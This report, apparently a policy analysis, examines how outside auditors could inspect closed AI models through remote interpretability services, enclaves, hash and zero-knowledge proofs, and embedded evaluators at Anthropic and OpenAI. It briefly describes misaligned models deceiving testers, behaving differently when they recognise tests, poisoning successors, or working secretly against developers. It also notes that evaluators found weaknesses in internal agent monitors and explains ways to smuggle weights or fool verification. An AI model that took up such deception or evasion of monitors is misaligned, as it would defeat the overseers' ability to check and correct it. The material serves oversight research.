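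In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) set up a European version of NDIF and let 16 researchers use it for about six weeks. Few gave feedback, but those who did liked it, and about half thought it saved them 10–30% of their time. Users also complained about interrupted jobs and waits of up to 30 minutes to download activations. Some wanted to select activations and fit a probe in a single job. That feature would also help security, because the best way to protect a secret model is to run the analysis where the model is hosted and send back very little data.

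### Versions for closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, published in March 2026, reports no closed model whose internal states researchers could obtain. OpenAI's contract with Goodfire has since created an exception, but only for that company.

Developers have remote-access systems for their own staff. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool for inspecting and changing large models on a remote cluster. Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, so each of them needs a separate running copy of the model, which is expensive. Because developers already know how to build such tools, giving auditors remote access would mostly mean restricting and securing them.

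NDIF's director, David Bau, proposed a version for closed models in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). Neutral hosts that did not compete with the developers would run the models, and a cap on outgoing data would make stealing the weights very slow. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), Bau, McGrath and two colleagues asked the US government to develop a national standard along these lines. Two of the four worked at Goodfire and Transluce, which stood to gain from such access. OpenAI has since admitted both organizations.

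Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call closed-model access technically feasible, and they are probably right, but a developer would have to solve several problems first.

The most obvious difficulty is where to host the model. NDIF runs on a university supercomputer that many other research groups use, and a developer would be unlikely to put its best model there. The developer could install NDIF's free software on its own machines, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer about which model was running.

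NDIF also requires researchers to download an empty version of the model, which has the names and sizes of its parts but not the weights. For a closed model, this would reveal much of the architecture. The developer could hide some of it by using standard names, such as "early layer" and "late layer", but this would make some experiments impossible.

Finally, the host must decide what code to accept. The 2024 version of nnsight built its lists from 217 basic operations, which a host could check fairly easily. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page, the current version captures the researcher's code and runs it directly. This is more flexible, but a host with secret weights would need to restrict what the code can do. Even a short list of permitted operations would not be completely safe, because of the composition attacks described earlier.

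### The Huawei centre

In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to reassure the British government about the equipment it was selling to UK phone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could inspect the company's source code. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior government cybersecurity official supervised the work and published annual reports.

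The inspectors found many defects. The board's 2019 report described a product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The report attributed such defects to poor engineering and said British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

However, the inspectors struggled to confirm that they were reading the right code. Phone networks run binaries, which are machine-executable files that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To check that the source code matches the binary in the network, an inspector compiles the source code and compares the two binaries. This works only if the same source code always produces the same binary, or if the inspector can explain every difference. Huawei's process for building its software was so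 complicated and poorly controlled that the centre often could not confirm a match. In 2018 and 2019, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks.

After years of access to Huawei's source code, reviewers still had not confirmed that it matched the software running in Huawei's products. AI auditors avoid part of this problem because a model's weights don't need compiling, but a developer could still show them one checkpoint and serve customers another. The product may also include filters, hidden instructions and a compressed version of the weights that behaves slightly differently. An auditor needs cryptographic or hardware evidence to prove that the audited model is the one in use.

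The centre is a more encouraging example of independence. Huawei paid for it, but it still produced severe public criticism of the company, probably because Huawei did not control the board's reports.

### What a checker would look for

The output checks for a model audit would depend on what the auditor wanted to take out.

| Output | What it could reveal | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy | Almost nothing | Limit how many figures leave |
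| The probe itself | The model's width, and anything hidden in its numbers | Keep it inside, or read the code that made it |
| A feature description | A customer's message or dangerous instructions | Have a person read it |
| A plot | The number of layers, or exact data stored in the file | Relabel the axes and release a flat image |

The probe can usually stay inside the controlled environment, because it works only on the activations of the model it came from and is no use to anyone who cannot run that model. If it has to leave, a specialist should read the auditor's code, and the host should then run that code itself to produce the file. Inspecting the file alone is not enough, because a dishonest auditor could hide stolen weights in the last digits of the probe's 16,384 numbers. Rounding those numbers would leave less room for hidden data.

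A feature description is a short phrase such as "text that resembles an exam question", often accompanied by the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If those passages come from real conversations, the auditor should replace them with public or invented ones. A person can easily check the twenty descriptions a report relies on, but not the descriptions of every feature in a sparse autoencoder. Ten-word descriptions of a million features would take about 670 hours to read.

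Plots can leak information about the model in less obvious ways. A chart of a probe's accuracy at every layer shows how many layers the model has, although the auditor could instead label the axis from 0% to 100% of the model's depth. Many chart files also store the exact value of every point, which the auditor could avoid by exporting the chart as a flat image.

The developer should check only for leaks. If it also judged whether the finding was convincing, it could block an embarrassing result by calling the method weak. In the UK, officers also check that outputs fit the aims of the project, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. For an AI audit, the vetting body should do that check.

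### When output checks get in the way

Output checks take a lot of staff time. ONS has apologised to researchers for slow clearance and replaced its earlier process with a single clearance level to reduce delays. Delays are more harmful in an interpretability audit because each result determines what the auditor tries next.

Where the check on results happens matters more than how fast it is. Suppose an investigation has 40 steps and each check takes two working days. If the auditor can see a result only after it has passed a check, the audit includes 80 working days of waiting, or 16 weeks. If the auditor can see everything inside the environment and needs a check only to take results out, doing so twice adds four working days.

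A secure room lets the auditor study a chart without releasing it, whereas in a remote system like NDIF, any result that reaches the auditor's laptop has already left the controlled environment. A remote system could reduce review delays by automatically releasing small results, such as a single accuracy figure, up to a daily limit, and holding anything larger for a person to review.

The checker may also be unable to judge the output. Statistical offices have rules of thumb, such as a minimum number of people behind each figure, but there is no agreed equivalent for activations. Offices have some experience with trained machine-learning models, which can memorise the records they learned from. ONS has a separate contact for researchers who want to add machine learning to an existing project, and it makes all researchers responsible for choosing methods that produce safe outputs. A developer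 could not rely on auditors in the same way to protect its weights.

The people best able to judge whether a result reveals a secret mostly work for the developer, which also has the strongest motive to exaggerate the danger of releasing it. The developer's staff could raise objections, but an outside specialist bound by confidentiality would decide whether to release the result. If nobody objected by a set deadline, the result should be released automatically, because otherwise the developer could block it by responding slowly.

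Interactive analysis is difficult in any tightly controlled environment. An auditor who changes a model's activations and then questions it may need dozens of exchanges, with each question depending on the previous answer. If only signed code may run near the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, the signed tools should include one for such conversations.

An auditor might want an AI agent to run thousands of small experiments, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but the best agents run on their developers' servers, which an auditor in a room without internet access cannot reach. The developer could supply one of its own models inside the environment. That would be a poor choice if the audit is testing whether the developer's models deceive their testers, since the agent might share the flaw it is looking for. An open model from another company, installed on the same machines, would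 be safer.

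## Hardware enclaves and cryptographic checks

An auditor who works on a developer's computers has to trust the developer not to read the tests, and not to run the analysis on a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Technology can replace some of this trust. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Cryptographic proofs can show which model gave an answer. They don't require special hardware, but they need far more computing. In 2026, Google used an enclave to let outsiders test one of its smaller models, and Anthropic released a proof system that works on a model with 400 billion weights. Neither company has reported using these techniques for an interpretability audit.

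### An audit inside an enclave

Suppose an auditor has registered a prediction about how a model recognises tests, and wants to check it on a thousand prompts that the developer has never seen. Under a procedure like the one that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe, the audit would go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the software that will run and on which results will come out. Each can practise on a mock version of the other's material.
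2. One side starts the enclave. The chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. The chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software and signs the list. This signed list is the hardware attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. Each also supplies a random number that has to appear in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
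5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the prompts, both encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, it runs and sends out the agreed results. The enclave then shuts down.

The developer may want to keep the code that runs its model secret, while the auditor fears that secret code could send the prompts to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can't send anything out, even without knowing what it computes.

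### What each side still has to trust

| Who | Has to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | The chip maker | It could mishandle the keys that certify its chips, and outsiders cannot inspect all of its firmware |
| Both sides | The approved software | A flaw in any layer could leak data |
| The developer | The agreed outputs | A program could return weights disguised as results |
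| The auditor | The developer's upload | The developer could supply the wrong model |
| Whoever does not own the machine | The machine's owner | The owner could attack the hardware |

Trask and colleagues now seem too optimistic in arguing that the machine's owner and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) in which someone with physical access to a server inserts a cheap device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An owner with such a key could forge an attestation for an enclave that does not exist, without Intel's help. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks.

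If the developer owns the machine, these attacks add little risk to the weights, because the developer already has them. The risk is mainly to the auditor, since the developer could read the auditor's prompts and train its next model to pass them, or fake the results. If the auditor owns the machine, the attacks put the weights at risk, which is worse. A neutral data centre, where both sides can inspect the server and neither can open it alone, is therefore safer than either side's own building.

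### Two trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with confidential data, ran a small enclave trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. It used the old, public GPT-2 model in place of a secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the computers needed only 71 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which would be a problem with a secret model.

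The first trial with real secrets came two years later. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

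The trial shows that a developer will put a commercial model in an enclave with somebody else's tests. But the evaluators had weaker protection than "double-blind" suggests, as Trask and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Gemini depends on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all of the code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, the problem that troubled the inspectors of Huawei's equipment. Google also owned the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would therefore have had little reason to change their mind.

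### Confidential computing on AI chips

The Gemini trial used a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. The hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights, and more to run. All of them would have to be inside the protected area, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues describe this multi-chip setup as their next step, so it remains untested for audits. Their 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

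Speed is probably a smaller problem. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, but that is a 2023 figure from Nvidia, not measured in the trial. An interpretability audit might slow down more, because the chip has to encrypt whatever it sends to the rest of the machine, and recordings of activations are very large.

The largest gap is the lack of support for interpretability tools. The Gemini trial only took prompts and returned replies, which is black-box testing with better privacy. In 2024, OpenMined named nnsight, the library behind the NDIF service, as a possible way to let auditors propose experiments without seeing the architecture, but neither trial used it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since agreed to research private evaluation methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

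### Which model did the auditor examine?

An attestation proves which program ran. It doesn't prove that the developer uploaded the same weights that its customers use.

A cryptographic hash solves part of this problem. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one weight of the toy model from 1 to 2 would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The enclave can hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the signed results. The auditor's report can then identify the model exactly without revealing it. (This would not work for the toy model, because someone could hash every combination of six small numbers until one matched. With billions of weights, guessing is hopeless.)

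The next step is to compare that hash with the deployed model's. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed audit results in a public registry, so that users can verify that they are using the audited model. This works if the model also runs in an enclave when it serves customers, since the enclave can attest to the hash of the weights it loaded. Few developers could do this for all their customers today. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and both Google and Anthropic rely heavily on these chips.

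Fingerprinting the model's activations while it answers takes fewer resources. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of a reply, and someone with the weights can later rerun the conversation and check that the activations match. In tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Song objects that customers cannot use such methods because they lack the weights, but an auditor with access to the weights could. The auditor would send a hundred requests from an ordinary customer account, ask the developer for the stored fingerprints, and rerun the conversations on the audited weights.

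A dishonest developer could still generate the reply with a cheaper model, then run the audited model over that text to produce a matching fingerprint. The auditor should also check that the audited model would have produced the same words, which requires the developer to record the random numbers used to select them.

A match between hashes proves only that two files are identical. A compressed version of the model has a different hash even if it behaves almost the same, so the report should list every version in service. Hidden instructions and safety filters need their own hashes. Hashes also can't rule out that the developer has another, more dangerous model.

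### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement is that a particular set of secret weights gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment, which, much like a hash, ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model and proves that every intermediate number follows from the earlier ones.

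The person checking the proof does not have to repeat every step. Suppose the developer's numbers are wrong by e₁ in one step and by e₂ in another. The checker picks a random number r, and the developer has to show that:

```
e₁ + r·e₂ = 0
```

This is true for every r if both steps are correct, but for at most one value of r if either is wrong. Because r has about 2⁶⁴ possible values, a cheating developer has essentially no chance of passing. Real systems combine billions of steps using related methods and add random numbers to hide the weights.

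These proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion weights, in a single run, by proving only a sample of its layers.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), FlashProve can prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method, cites a time of 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs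 to read the prompt.

That is practical for an audit. In large batches, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100. If the test-recognition audit padded each of its 2,000 prompts to 1,024 tokens, proving the first token of every reply would take about five hours. But one token is often not enough to tell whether the model is refusing. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, though by a looser standard.

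Solberg's own system, Sable, proves complete replies. It took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. AI chips normally round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version would pick a different next token from the original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A developer could remove this mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, if it accepted the loss of accuracy.

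Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the computation that the developer actually ran. The idea is promising, but one of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At the default settings, a developer could also skip just under half of the computation in every reply without being caught.

The main drawback of all these proofs for auditors is that the developer runs the model and so sees the prompts. A proof stops the developer from swapping the model, but an auditor who wants to keep the tests secret still needs an enclave.

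### Interpretability with fixed code

Some interpretability work, such as fitting a probe, suppressing a known pattern or counting refusals, suits an enclave well because the procedure is fixed and the result is short. In principle, these procedures could also be added to a zero-knowledge proof. A linear probe, for example, only multiplies and adds numbers that the proof already covers.

Exploration is much harder because each step needs approval before it runs, as in the weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 40 steps would take almost 19 hours of calls, and the process would be slower with real secrets. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, are now the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Approving a flexible tool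 once would avoid most of these calls but could allow composition attacks.

When an auditor in a double-blind audit examines individual examples, such as the activations behind one strange reply, the developer cannot do the usual output check without seeing the auditor's secret prompts. The missing check hardly matters when the results are ordinary replies, but a file of activations could contain hidden weights. Either the approved program would have to limit how much it returns, or a neutral checker trusted by both sides would have to read the results.

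### What is ready for a frontier model

| Technique | Largest reported use | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the weights | Works at any size | Yes |
| Activation fingerprints | Research tests | Ready for a pilot, if the auditor can rerun the model |
| Enclave for prompts and replies | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one chip | For small models |
| Enclave for interpretability | Neither trial attempted it | No |
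| Zero-knowledge proofs of replies | 400.7 billion weights | For spot checks, if the developer accepts whole-number arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of interpretability results | None of these systems reports one | No |

Developers should start hashing every audited model now, because it takes almost no effort and makes it much harder to dispute later which version the auditor saw.

Enclaves would be most useful at the end of an interpretability audit, when the auditor has finished exploring in a secure room and only has to test the registered prediction on the second thousand prompts. If the model is too big for an enclave, the test can run on the developer's ordinary machines. The developer would then see the prompts, so the auditor should hand them over only after the developer has committed to a hash of the weights, and should not reuse them.

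## Evaluators working inside the developer

Developers have mostly tried a simpler approach than enclaves and proofs, which is to host embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices and on its systems for a few days, weeks or months. Anthropic hosted the first embedded evaluator in March 2026, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

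An evaluator on the premises can see things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor, possibly long before the public can use either. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Records of a model's ordinary work can also show behaviour that tests miss.

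Embedding evaluators also keeps the developer's secrets on its own equipment, and other industries have embedded inspectors for years. They work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories, as Charnock and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study led by the research institute GovAI.

### Short placements, March to October

In the March placement, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Around the same time, METR ran a broader exercise without embedding staff, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one, after the developers had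 approved which non-public facts it could contain. Outsiders can therefore test a secret model remotely, but embedding also gives them access to the live systems around the model and the people who run them.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face attack. Besides lacking access to the model involved, the small team had far too much material to read in that time, so it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

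In October, METR published the results of another exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and they too found several new vulnerabilities.

At each company, one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find weaknesses in its monitoring. This is good evidence that embedding evaluators is worthwhile, though a fresh team of the company's own staff might have found some of the same weaknesses. It is not evidence about weight-level access, because evaluators can attack a monitoring system without looking inside the model.

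### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever other companies did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

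"Employee-like" access is a vague term, since an accountant and an alignment researcher at the same company have very different access. Charnock and colleagues define it more strictly as access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. An evaluator with an interpretability question should get weight-level access under this definition, because the developer's own researchers need it to answer the same question.

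On 22 September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Much of the document depends on two terms, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, and should state the conditions it covers. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. For example, a developer might argue that its staff can safely use a new model because the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, and because monitoring would catch any misbehaviour. Assessors would check the evidence for both claims and whether staff kept to the stated conditions.

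OpenAI also wants assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception. It offers "grey box access", a loosely defined term, for tests of its safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published eight days later, also proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedding evaluators may accomplish little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on development decisions.

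An audit that tests claims has a clear question to answer. But if the developer writes all the claims, it can leave out the awkward ones, as it can in a compliance audit, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

### The fight over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

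One of those people told Reuters about two measures under discussion. The first would have the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work. This might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but it would also show the developer the evaluator's tests, and staff would probably say less in an interview with a colleague listening. The second would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations.

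A third source identified a harder problem. The information needed to judge a model's risk is often what the company considers its most valuable secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to deceive because of how the developer scored its answers during training. The evaluator can publish that conclusion, but readers can't judge it without knowing something about the scoring, which a competitor might also want to know.

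Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at the company, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

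This is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

### Anthropic's embedded team

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October look generous. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

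Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These categories are much narrower than Anthropic's right, three weeks later, to redact "any non-public information" from METR's assessment. Either that assessment fell under a separate agreement, or the announced terms are less firm than they sound. The exception for architecture also affects interpretability audits more than other kinds, since even their charts can reveal architecture.

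It is unclear whether METR has the tools Anthropic's researchers use to study activations. If so, METR could repeat the interpretability analyses in Anthropic's system cards, and this would be the first embedded placement to give an independent nonprofit weight-level access to a leading closed model.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead see the information in private and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeating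 a test is difficult when only one team has access inside the developer. At a minimum, that team should record a hash of the model and keep its test code so that a second team could run the same test later.

Other developers have done less. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention no similar statement from Google DeepMind, whose safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Google, Meta and xAI have promised under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, but the accord does not require the auditors to work on site.

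### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different job.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | What is going wrong in training runs? | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? |
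| Length | Four months | Continuing collaboration | Two planned assessments | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Models in training | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Other material | Training data, evaluation results, flagged behaviour | Goodfire's own analysis platform | Records of training, tests and monitoring | Raw reasoning, past transcripts, safety case documents |
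| Access to internals announced | No | Yes | No | No |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Subject to its agreement with OpenAI | One report, covering released models only |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and learns from scores on its attempts.)

Apollo's placement is much larger than the earlier ones. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six. If they all work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's March placement at Anthropic.

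METR can set its own priorities within the training run and decide which experiments to do next, so it can follow up a surprising result without negotiating a new question. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on METR's second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms:

- **Money.** Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
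- **Staff.** OpenAI can screen each person for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **More access.** Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- **Disputes.** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings.

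The rule about publishing refusals would be good to include in every access agreement, because a developer could still refuse but would know that the public will hear about it.

The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the worst term. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers while the released ones did not, the board committee would learn about it, but the public would get a report only about the released models. That report could be accurate and still mislead readers about the company. Transluce has already disclosed the restriction, so it could at least state in the report that it had examined an internal model and could not discuss the results.

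An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that an early checkpoint cheated on its safety tests and the team retrained it. Apollo could look for the incident in the training records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

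This rule is reasonable because employees get things wrong, and a report should not present one person's remark as the company's position. It also gives Apollo a strong reason to ask for records at the start. But an evaluator with four months and a long list of questions may drop those whose answers are hard to confirm.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In this respect, Apollo's redaction terms are better than Transluce's published ones. OpenAI's general protocols for embedded assessments cover the secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

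### What Goodfire does

Goodfire's placement is the only one of the four with announced access to model internals. Its interpretability researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse those internals on the company's own platform. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses.

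OpenAI set an important precedent for access when it decided to let an outside company with commercial interests run interpretability tools on its models, apparently including models still in training. It would now struggle to argue that such access is too dangerous in principle for an independent auditor who passed the same checks and worked in the same room.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is a poor precedent for auditing. An auditor has to report its judgement to someone other than the people whose work it examined, and nothing in Goodfire's announced task requires this. If Goodfire discovered that a training run was teaching a model to recognise tests, it would tell OpenAI's researchers, who could fix the problem before release. The model would be safer, but the public might never learn that this had happened, or how often. The phrase "Analyze model internals" also leaves open whether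 Goodfire may change activations or only read them.

Fixing models with Goodfire's tools could make later audits harder. If researchers keep adjusting training until a probe for test recognition stops responding, the model may have stopped recognising tests, or it may still recognise them in a way the probe misses. An auditor who later used a similar probe could not tell which. Goodfire should therefore record which probes influenced training, and the auditor should use different ones.

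Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is also unusually close. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about remaining a separate company, but it does not make Goodfire a neutral judge of OpenAI's models.

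OpenAI could make this arrangement more like an audit without admitting anyone new. Apollo has to assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, and it cannot do this from the written reasoning alone. Apollo could choose the prompts and register a prediction, Goodfire could run the probes and suppress the relevant patterns, and Apollo could publish the result. Apollo would remain responsible for the conclusion, and OpenAI would not have to give the internals to another organisation.

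### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. The last column compares their recommendations with the announced terms at OpenAI.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, restrictions on those agents, model alignment | All three at a minimum | Mostly alignment and monitoring |
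| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees | Selected models, records and staff |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | Fixed for Apollo and Transluce |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after incidents, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | When OpenAI agrees |
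| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance, but OpenAI decides on extra access for Transluce |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | Reports with redactions |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government | For Transluce, executives and a board committee |

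The most important difference is who must justify a decision about access. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to grant every request unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. At OpenAI, Transluce has to ask for access, and OpenAI decides. An auditor who unexpectedly needed activations would have a much stronger position under the GovAI rule, because the developer's own researchers use activations for the same purpose and the developer would have to explain a refusal.

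Their case for continuous assessment is also strong. AI systems change so quickly that the findings of a six-week visit can be out of date soon after the report appears, and a developer that knows when the evaluators will leave can postpone whatever it doesn't want them to see. But continuous assessment increases the risk of the cultural capture that Lilian Edwards warned about. Rotating the staff would help, but each new group would need time to learn the systems.

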